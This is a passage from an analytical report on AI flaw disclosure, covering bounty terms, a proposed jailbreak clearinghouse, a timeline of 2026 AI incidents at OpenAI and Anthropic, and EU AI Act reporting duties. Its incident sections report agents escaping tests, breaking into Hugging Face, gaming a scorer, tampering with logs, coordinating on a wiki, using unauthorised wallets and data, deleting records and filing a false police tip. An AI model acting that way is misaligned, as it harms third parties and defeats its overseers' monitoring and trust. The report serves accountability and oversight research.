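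Another reason is that some flaws can't be fixed one at a time. OpenAI has argued that problems with a model's safety "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features". According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google left jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment issues out of the AI bounty it announced in October 2025, though it still encourages people to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

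The vendors are probably right that paying for each new wording of the same trick would be wasteful, since a company could spend heavily and be no safer. It could still log the reports, group them by method and publish the totals, which would cost little and show whether the problem was getting better.

Publishing a working attack before a fix can also harm customers. In May, Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) objected that people had put customers at "unnecessary risk" by publishing several flaws without telling the company first. This is a good argument for delaying publication, and for withholding attack code while customers install an update, but not for permanent silence. Strict terms can backfire. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a researcher's publication of six Microsoft flaws as an example of what happens when vendors make legal threats or break commitments.

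They also suggest that a developer may prefer not to acknowledge a report because a written record of the risk might later help someone prove in court that the developer was negligent. There is no proof that this explains any particular failure to respond, and an understaffed safety team would look the same from outside.

### A shared scheme and a clearinghouse

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes three changes to flaw reporting for general-purpose AI. People who find flaws would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Vendors would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

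A single vendor's bounty can't solve the problem of finders not knowing who can fix a flaw. For example, the company behind a mail assistant may have built it on another developer's model, and the finder may not know which of the two can fix the flaw. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's developer or tell finders which model they use. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers including Longpre released in July 2026, already sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center.

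A broad scope would bring in more weak reports, and the standard form would only partly help to sort them. Wider distribution would also give more people a working attack before there is a fix. A vendor can still ignore a properly filed report, but the scheme would at least leave a copy outside the vendor, which an ordinary bounty does not.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would verify submitters' identities, grade each jailbreak against a common standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time. After developers had a limited time to fix the flaw, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish, pay them a bounty funded by developers, and release figures for each model on the frequency and severity of jailbreaks and the time taken to fix them. Developers would no longer grade their own failures, and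 researchers could compare vendors.

A collection of working jailbreaks would be a target for thieves and spies, so the clearinghouse would need better security than most non-profits have. Once a flaw is fixed, it could delete the full prompts and keep only a description. If the clearinghouse depends on developers for money, it may grade them gently. A levy that no company could withdraw would reduce this risk. Some researchers may refuse to prove their identity to a body that reports to governments.

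The time limit is harder to settle. If a jailbreak has no reliable fix, the clearinghouse must either publish while the attack still works or extend the secrecy, perhaps for years. The best compromise seems to be to publish the jailbreak's existence and severity but not its method, though even that may help attackers find it.

### Model terms for a bounty

Most vendors could adopt better terms now, without waiting for a clearinghouse. The following would meet their reasonable concerns while leaving a public record:

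1. The vendor accepts reports of any security or safety flaw in a released product. It can refuse to pay for some types, but it gives every report that includes a working demonstration a reference number and a reply.
2. The finder can publish when the vendor releases a fix or 90 days after the report, whichever comes first. OpenAI's original target was also 90 days. The vendor can get one extension of 30 days by giving its reasons in writing.
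3. The finder withholds working attack code for 30 days after the fix if customers have to install an update. If there is no complete fix by the deadline, the finder publishes the affected product, the possible harm and any precautions, but not the code.
4. If the vendor rejects a report or calls the behaviour intended, the finder can publish at once, subject to the limits on dangerous content below.
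5. The finder never publishes instructions for weapons or other people's personal data. The finder can still publish the model's name, the date, the type of safeguard that failed and whether the vendor has fixed it.
6. At any time, the finder can tell other affected vendors, a coordination centre, a public authority or a CVE Numbering Authority.
7. Payment doesn't depend on silence beyond these limits. A finder who states a deadline that the terms allow keeps the bounty.
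8. The safe harbour covers anyone who follows the published rules, including people who earn no bounty. An outside arbiter decides disputes about good faith.
9. Each year the vendor publishes how many reports it received, accepted, rejected and fixed, with the reasons for rejection and the typical time to a fix. It counts reports made under an NDA too.

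## Tracing how AI developers disclosed their own incidents

Bug bounties bring in reports of flaws that outsiders find, but there may be no outsider to report it when an intruder enters a developer's network or one of the developer's models breaks into someone else's. These incidents are easier to compare using the same dates for each: when the event happened, when the developer noticed, when it told those affected and any authority, when the news became public, and when someone corrected the first account.

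### OpenAI's 2023 intrusion

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff and its board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the case on 4 July 2024, after people familiar with it talked to a reporter.

According to the newspaper, executives stayed silent because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Both reasons may have been sound, but outsiders could not question them for more than 14 months.

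### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI acted much faster in July 2026, though the victim still announced the incident first. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, AI agents running in its tests broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

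On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems prompted an investigation. The next day, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence and found the same stolen credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own models were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

That is two days from detection to publication, but only if detection means the alert of 19 July. OpenAI had several earlier warnings:

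- In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June a security alert led responders to one of the cybersecurity tests. The on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop.
- On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal system. They took it offline, and on 6 July they told the maker of the software about the flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July.

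The break-in at Hugging Face began four days after that. OpenAI took 24 days to publish, counting from the June alert, or about eight weeks, counting from late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July alert did not grasp the significance of what the other team had seen. So the company had the information, but it had not reached the people who would have had to act on it. The early events were arguably near misses, and a rule that covers only completed harm would not have required OpenAI to report them.

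OpenAI's first announcement left out many details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding more information, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report came out 36 days after the first announcement, together with a 91-page analysis by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

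The analysis showed that the attack involved many more agents than had been reported. In late July, CTech was still describing the escape of a single autonomous agent. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR and Redwood identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and found that 700 of them took part in the attack.

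It also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In early accounts, they were searching for answers to their test, but METR and Redwood found that they could already produce the answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had obtained by cheating. As part of this, they tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. Their motive to alter the logs matters to anyone who later relies on a developer's logs to establish what happened.

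OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, and its report identifies one affected company only as "Organization 1". OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their independent analysis doesn't cover the warnings in May and June, which are most relevant to what OpenAI knew and when.

The August report also disclosed that during separate tests in May, agents had used Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally exposed. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July break-in, but agents were using other people's accounts about two months before the public heard of any such behaviour.

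### The German wiki and OpenAI's backlog

OpenAI was much less forthcoming about another case. For roughly two months in 2026, its agents used a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers to swap tips on cheating in tests. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 of the agents' posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and Reuters reported the case the same day. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the case.

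Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, gives the fullest account of OpenAI's silence about the incident. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied only that its lawyers had pressured anyone, whereas the employees had accused executives. It did not say when it had learned of the case.

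On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when it received the report. It may therefore have known about the incident before the public did. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

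OpenAI said in its defence that it regarded the wiki incident as a case of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, much like others it had already disclosed. It added that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. This defence is partly reasonable, because posting on a dormant wiki does less damage than breaking into a company, and nobody had agreed which incidents developers should report. But the lack of a standard can't explain why OpenAI said nothing after July, when legislators were asking that question.

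On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced a voluntary disclosure procedure. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee can flag a case. OpenAI will publish cases that are ready within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, go on a slower track. This gives OpenAI the most flexibility in the cases most likely to have harmed someone outside the company, although it says it may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating.

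By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the latest four, all from June. OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, a model paid with cryptocurrency on 26 June from a wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

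In another incident, which OpenAI rated critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI did not name the website. Another AI model was grading the task and might have caught the behaviour early, but it did not consistently flag it.

The most recent incident on the page, from 6 October, appeared there within ten days. This suggests OpenAI can now publish quickly if it notices an incident quickly, though it is a single case.

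In the two news accounts, Fried and Sabin date the oldest incident to October 2025, while Forlini dates it to January 2026. One entry on the company's page covers two uploads of files to public websites, in October and in January, so the page may list it under the later date. Combining events in one entry can make incidents hard to count, even from a company's own list.

### Anthropic's transcript searches

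Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July while searching 141,006 past test runs. It told the three affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The incidents involved six of the runs, or about one in 23,500.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

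The July search missed the fourth break-in because Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts so that it could publish quickly. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while assembling records for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was responsible for the break-in.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts from cybersecurity tests, other evaluations, training and elsewhere, according to its report of 9 September. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reported finding the same four incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

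The result is reassuring, with two reservations. First, a Claude model did the second review, and Anthropic found that some of its automated monitors would have missed one of the break-ins because the attacking model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Second, the total of four excludes a case that an outside tester made public. On 4 August, two testing organisations disclosed further attempts by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to get into other people's systems, some of them successful. One of the organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute, had documented 19 actions by the models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

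The September report also revised the July account in three ways, all unfavourable to Anthropic:

- In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and biased in how they read the evidence. It said it should not have made such strong claims from Claude's own statements.
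- In July it pointed out that its newest model had stopped once it recognised a real target. When researchers reran the model from points in that transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, so stopping may have been luck.
- In July it said that one model had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September it added that the model had deleted records.

Anthropic attributed the weakness of its first analysis to wanting to disclose quickly. That is a plausible reason for the weak account of what the model believed, but it less obviously explains why Anthropic left out the deletion, which customers of the affected company would have wanted to know about at once.

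### A false police tip, and Meta

Anthropic's next report, on 9 October, described an incident from 18 July. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page belonging to the Philadelphia police, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026), the report also covered a model that submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic did not name that website.

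Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October about a false homicide tip from Claude, 81 days after the event. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reported the incident before Anthropic published its planned report. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but a more convincing one could have sent detectives after the wrong person.

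The false tip predates the September search. According to the report on that search, it found no other cases as serious as the four break-ins. That finding can still be accurate, because a false tip is not a break-in, but a reader of the report could easily have concluded that Anthropic's models had done nothing else of note on the open internet.

Much less is known about Meta. After press reports, the company confirmed that one of its models had hacked a real company during a safety test. By 10 August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had listed Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies disclosing such incidents.

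### Comparing the delays

Dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year. Where a developer gave only a month, the delay is a range. A dash marks a date missing from the accounts above.

| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Told those affected | Became public | Days from event to noticing | Days from noticing to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, intrusion | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Staff and board, April 2023 | 4 July 2024, through the press | — | At least 431 |
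| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | 6–8 | 2 |
| OpenAI, German wiki | About two months | — | — | 4 September by outsiders, 5 September by OpenAI | — | Weeks, according to employees |
| OpenAI, cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | September | — | 12–16 October | 67–96 | 12–45 |
| Anthropic, first three break-ins | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | 30 July | 85–114 for the earliest | 6 |
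| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | 182–242 | 9–39 |
| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October | 9 October | At most 81 | At least 2 |
| Meta, hacked company | — | — | — | By 10 August | — | — |

Where both delays are known, most of the time passed before the developer noticed anything. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would have done little to shorten that delay. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes the same point about existing reporting duties, and adds that few other developers could afford a search on this scale. But people inside OpenAI knew about the 2023 intrusion and the wiki when the public did not, so a deadline could have changed the outcome in those cases.

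Most of the discoveries came from deliberate searches, usually in response to something outside the company. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's first review, and preparing records for METR led to the discovery of the fourth case. OpenAI found further containment failures while investigating the Hugging Face break-in. This fits the earlier argument that a vendor has little reason to look for harm to third parties until someone else raises the subject.

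Outsiders were also the first to publish surprisingly often. They included a victim, a newspaper, volunteers reading a wiki's edit history, a government tester and a police department, none of whom needed the developer's permission. But each case had left traces visible to others or had witnesses willing to talk. An incident without either would have stayed secret unless the developer published it.

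The important corrections, which took 36 days at OpenAI and 41 at Anthropic, made the incidents look worse. One innocent explanation is that investigators find more as they continue. Another possibility is that a company prefers the more favorable interpretation while the evidence is thin. In either case, it is sensible to treat a developer's first account as a minimum estimate of severity. Punishing companies for correcting themselves would be a mistake, though, because they could avoid the punishment by publishing later or never reopening the question.

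Notice to authorities is the hardest step to put a date on. The authority itself can withhold the date, as the Commission did when it refused to say when it heard about the wiki. Whether the law required these reports depends on the jurisdiction and on how each law defines an incident.

### Tens of thousands of episodes

The published cases are a tiny part of what the companies are examining. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure comes from unnamed sources, who said it could grow much larger.

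The count combines internal tests with real-world events, and failed attempts with successful ones. The episodes range from getting round a guardrail to hijacking a website, and some come from exercises much like red-teaming, in which a company tries to make its model misbehave. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies, but investigators had not finished, so some of them may have.

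The count of episodes also doesn't account for the number of test runs. In Mills's example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in an experiment where it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts, all in conditions that Anthropic had designed to provoke them. A developer that ran twice as many tests would have twice as many episodes, even though its model was no more dangerous.

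It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face break-in could be counted as one incident, 700 attacking agents or 70,000 messages. The number also depends heavily on the stage at which someone counts. Anthropic's search narrowed 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million flagged ones, and then to four break-ins. A source could have accurately described the 9.2 million as "under review", but the resulting headline would have been absurd.

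The report is still useful evidence that known cases are a small selection. Readers could learn more from it if they knew how many episodes touched a real outside system, how many of those succeeded, and how many runs the companies had searched.

### Why the most open companies look worst

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 24 publicly documented incidents, most of which probably happened in real use. The selection is uneven, with 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards (the long reports it publishes about its models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Thirteen of the 24 concern a single model, Mythos Preview.

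The collection attributes seven times as many incidents to Anthropic as to OpenAI, and none to Google, Meta or xAI. These differences probably reflect how the incidents were collected rather than how often each company's models misbehave. The compilers had an AI agent search public documents and kept the incidents that were described in enough detail, so a company that writes detailed reports supplies most of the cases. The collection also includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously, so at least some developers have cases they will discuss only if they aren't named.

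The same bias affects the delays in the table, which includes only published cases. If the unpublished cases include many that developers have known about for years, the typical delay is far longer than the table shows. Cases that left traces on other people's systems are probably overrepresented too, because outsiders could find them.

Anthropic's 481 million transcripts and OpenAI's page of 19 incidents show that both companies had serious failures they didn't notice for months. They are poor evidence that these two companies have the worst record. A developer that has published nothing may have had no such failures, or may never have looked for them.

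## Reporting a serious incident under the EU AI Act

OpenAI reported at least two of its 2026 incidents to the European Commission, and lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The AI Act contains two duties to report a "serious incident", which bind different companies and started on different dates.

### Two duties to report

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that depends mainly on what the AI is for. This category includes systems used in recruitment, education and biometrics, and AI built into some regulated products.

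| | Article 55(1)(c) | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office, and national authorities "as appropriate" | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
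| Applies | Since 2 August 2025 | Formally since 2 August 2026, but in practice probably from December 2027 |

Many AI vendors have neither duty. If the company behind the invented mail assistant built it on another developer's model, the company is not the model's provider, and an email assistant is not normally a high-risk system. A stranger could then use the assistant to steal files from a thousand customers, and the company would not have to report it under the AI Act. Other laws might still require a report, particularly if the files contain personal data.

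The 15-day limit in Article 73 runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance is that deployers should tell the provider within 24 hours. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

Article 73 also requires a provider investigating a serious incident to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. A vendor can change a hosted service in minutes, but this rule would make it legally risky to patch the service silently after a serious incident. The rule doesn't cover flaws that have caused no known harm, because those are not serious incidents.

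### What counts as a serious incident

Both duties depend on Article 3(49), which defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly causes one of four kinds of harm. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined, so some of what follows is interpretation.

- **Death, or serious harm to a person's health.** A security failure could qualify if, for example, an attacker changed the advice that a medical assistant gave to patients.
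- **"Serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.** Both adjectives have to be true. An attack that cuts off a city's electricity for a day is serious, but engineers can restore the supply, so a provider could argue that the disruption was reversible.
- **Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.** Data protection law is the obvious example. The word "serious" doesn't appear here, so even a small leak might qualify. But data protection law requires appropriate security and not perfect security, so a company can suffer a breach without infringing anything.
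- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** Deleting a company's database could qualify. It is less clear that copying the database would, since the owner still has it.

The definition excludes much of what a security team would call an incident:

| Security failure | Probable result |
|---|---|
| A flaw that nobody is known to have used | Outside, because no harm followed |
| An attack that a filter stopped | Outside, for the same reason |
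| An intruder who reads staff messages about unreleased technology, as at OpenAI in 2023 | Outside, because no AI system failed and none of the four harms followed |
| A stranger who uses an assistant to take a customer's personal file | Possibly inside, if the vendor infringed data protection law |
| Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Unclear, since it depends on whether copying them is serious harm to property |

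The theft of a leading model's weights is among the worst security failures a developer could have, so it is odd that the EU AI Act leaves unclear whether it counts as a serious incident. The Act's definition suits a regulator who wants to know about injuries, but works badly for learning of failures before anyone is hurt.

### Deadlines and contents in the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay" but doesn't set a deadline in days. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, does. Its safety and security chapter is relevant only to what the Commission calls a "small number" of providers of the most advanced models. OpenAI signed the code in 2025.

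In Commitment 9 of that chapter, signatories promise to track, document and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". They have to report if they establish, or suspect with reasonable likelihood, that their model's involvement led to one of these harms:

| Harm | Code of Practice | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
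| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which can be later than the starting point in Article 73. OpenAI knew of the intrusion at Hugging Face by 17 July 2026, when it asked whether its own data was safe, but it apparently did not suspect its own models until 19 or 20 July.

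Neither starting point helps when a company has not noticed an incident. The Code does ask signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, but those sources would not have revealed Anthropic's break-ins, which had left no public trace before the company searched its transcripts.

The initial report has to cover seven points, as far as the company knows them:

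1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the evidence of the model's involvement
6. what the company has done or plans to do
7. anything it recommends that the authorities do

The company must add a root-cause analysis later, including the inputs that led to the model's behaviour and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. If it doesn't yet have some of this information, it has to say so in the report.

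Until an incident is resolved, the company updates its report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution, and the company keeps its records for at least five years. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The company itself first judges whether it has done this, but it gains little by delaying, because the four-weekly updates continue until then.

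Signatories can put several similar incidents into one report. This saves work, but it makes the number of reports the AI Office receives a poor count of incidents.

Near misses don't need a report of their own. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act doesn't mention them, while the Code makes them a reason to reassess a company's safety framework or update its report on a model. Under this scheme, OpenAI's warnings in May and June would have belonged in its internal records, and the AI Office would have been entitled to hear about them only after the July break-in, as part of the pattern behind it.

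The Code and the Act also don't match on cybersecurity breaches. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious ones, but Article 3(49) doesn't list such breaches as a harm, and the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions. On a strict reading, a breach is therefore reportable only if it also causes one of the four harms in the Act, and the Code only shortens the deadline for reporting it. On a broader reading, the Code treats a serious breach as in itself a harm to property or to rights. The broader reading is more sensible, since the strict one would often exclude the theft of model weights, but a company that wants to stay silent has a respectable argument for the strict one.

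### The template and the promise about wrongdoing

The Commission has published a reporting template for general-purpose models with systemic risk, separate from the draft template for high-risk systems. A summary by the law firm act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, lists the same nine kinds of information as the Code. The firm was surprised to find no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, anyone counting reports could easily count the same incident three times.

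According to act legal, the Commission also says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code contains a similar statement. This should lower R, the cost of reporting in the earlier model, because a company can report an ambiguous event without conceding that it broke the law.

The reduction is probably small. The statement concerns what reporting means and isn't a promise that the Commission will ignore the facts in the report. A root-cause analysis that describes ignored warnings would help an investigator whether or not the company admits fault. The statement also doesn't prevent a victim from suing. Even act legal says it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

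Reporting to the AI Office is also different from telling the public. When the Commission confirmed OpenAI's report on the German wiki, it did not even name the article that applied. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Act lets the Commission share information with countries outside the EU that have agreed to keep it confidential. Customers get no such access, so they would depend on what the vendor publishes even if it complied fully.

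### Providers that have not signed the Code

Article 55 still requires a provider that hasn't signed the Code to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay, but the Code's deadlines of two to 15 days don't bind it directly. Providers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*), so one that hasn't signed has to show by other means that its procedures are adequate.

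Signing the Code gives less protection than meeting such a standard would. According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. The law, as published on EUR-Lex, also removes the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act. A signatory can cite its compliance with the Code in its defence, but the AI Office can still find that the signatory broke Article 55.

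In practice, the AI Office will probably judge all providers by the Code's deadlines. A non-signatory that took six weeks to report a cyberattack would have to explain why that was not undue delay when its competitors had promised to report within five days.

### When the rules apply

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 55, including the duty to report |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, and most of the remaining Act, including Article 73 |
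| 2 December 2027 | Core rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Core rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus created the 2027 and 2028 dates, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes as a significant postponement from August 2026. It postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in another chapter, so the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

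But Section 1 contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see how any provider could breach Article 73. A regulator might argue that the reporting duty already covers systems that plainly will be high-risk, but a company facing a fine would have a strong counterargument.

The Act will generally apply to high-risk systems marketed before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 73 indefinitely, which would give its vendor a reason to describe every later update as minor.

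The Omnibus changed who receives some reports. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will generally report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. There are exceptions, including for systems in regulated products. Companies such as OpenAI and Google will therefore often report to the AI Office under both duties.

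The guidance on Article 73 was due by 2 August 2025. The European Commission presented a draft on 26 September (*AI Act*, 2025) and invited comments until 7 November. Providers should check for a final version before relying on details such as the 24-hour rule for deployers. According to Freshfields, the draft covers only Article 73, so it would not settle how to read Article 55.

### Applying the law to the Hugging Face breach

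The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best available test of Article 55.

| Element | Facts | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model | Very likely |
| An incident or malfunction of an AI system | The agents left their test environment and attacked another company | Yes |
| One of the four harms | Access to internal datasets and service credentials | Disputed |
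| Awareness of the model's involvement | An alert on 19 July and matching evidence on 20 July | Yes |
| An activity that the Act covers | An internal test | Disputed |

Nobody died, and no published account describes irreversible damage to critical infrastructure. The remaining grounds for calling the incident serious are fundamental rights and property. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it was still assessing whether the attacker had reached customer or partner data, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). If the datasets held personal data, OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that no fundamental-rights obligation was at stake.

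The case for serious harm to property depends on how much the response cost Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena write that the models "imposed a real cost on an uninvolved third party" but describe the monetary harm as limited. They were discussing US laws with much higher thresholds, but the same facts matter under the EU AI Act.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Code supports their view of this case, since it lists cyberattacks among the breaches that must be reported within five days. On that basis, OpenAI's report was due by 24 or 25 July. Bastians and Herbosch confirm that OpenAI informed the AI Office.

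A company could counter that the Code can't add a fifth harm to the Act, and that copying a few datasets and credentials is not serious harm to property. This is a fair reading of Article 3(49) alone, but it is less convincing from a company that signed the Code, because a reader of the Code would expect a signatory to report when its model hacks another company.

One of Anthropic's break-ins fits the definition better, because the model deleted records from the victim's database. Anthropic found its first three cases on 24 July, so under the Code's five-day limit a report would have been due by 29 July, the day before it told the public. The deletion became public only in September. An early report to the AI Office could also have left out the deletion, but the Code's updates every four weeks are meant to supply such missing details.

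The German wiki incident is at the other extreme. Hennis finds that the agents' posts don't clearly amount to any of the four harms, but OpenAI reported the incident anyway. Hennis suggests that the Code's statement about wrongdoing made this easier, and that a narrow reading would have looked bad when OpenAI had just said it needed to disclose more. Nobody outside knows whether OpenAI sent the report before or after journalists found the story, so the report is weaker evidence of candour than it could be.

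### The dispute over research and unreleased models

Even if the harm was serious enough, OpenAI could argue that the Act did not apply to the test. The Act exempts "research, testing and development" of AI systems and models that have not been placed on the market or put into service. MLex (2026) explains that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that it's unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained.

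The argument for the exemption is that OpenAI intended a closed test and at least one of the models was unreleased. A developer can't easily follow rules for real-world testing if it doesn't know it is testing in the real world. Lawmakers may also have wanted to let researchers provoke dangerous behaviour in a laboratory without filing a report each time, and a broad duty to report could lead companies to test less.

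There are several replies:

- The test stopped being contained when the agents reached the internet. Hugging Face was a real company whatever OpenAI had intended.
- Arnold and Llerena distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from the unreleased model, which implies that Sol was already available. MLex describes the models involved simply as unreleased. If Sol was on the EU market, the exemption is much harder to apply to it.
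- OpenAI had switched off some of Sol's safeguards for the test, but that doesn't necessarily make it a different model. The Code generally treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model.
- Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, and the Code's reporting commitment covers the model's whole lifecycle.

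The last reply is weaker than it looks for a model that has never been released, because the Code's wording can't override an exemption in the Act. A provider could argue that only models that are eventually released have a lifecycle that begins before release.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market when the provider builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer whose staff use an unreleased model for everyday programming may therefore have duties under the Act. It is less clear that running the same model in a test counts as putting it into service.

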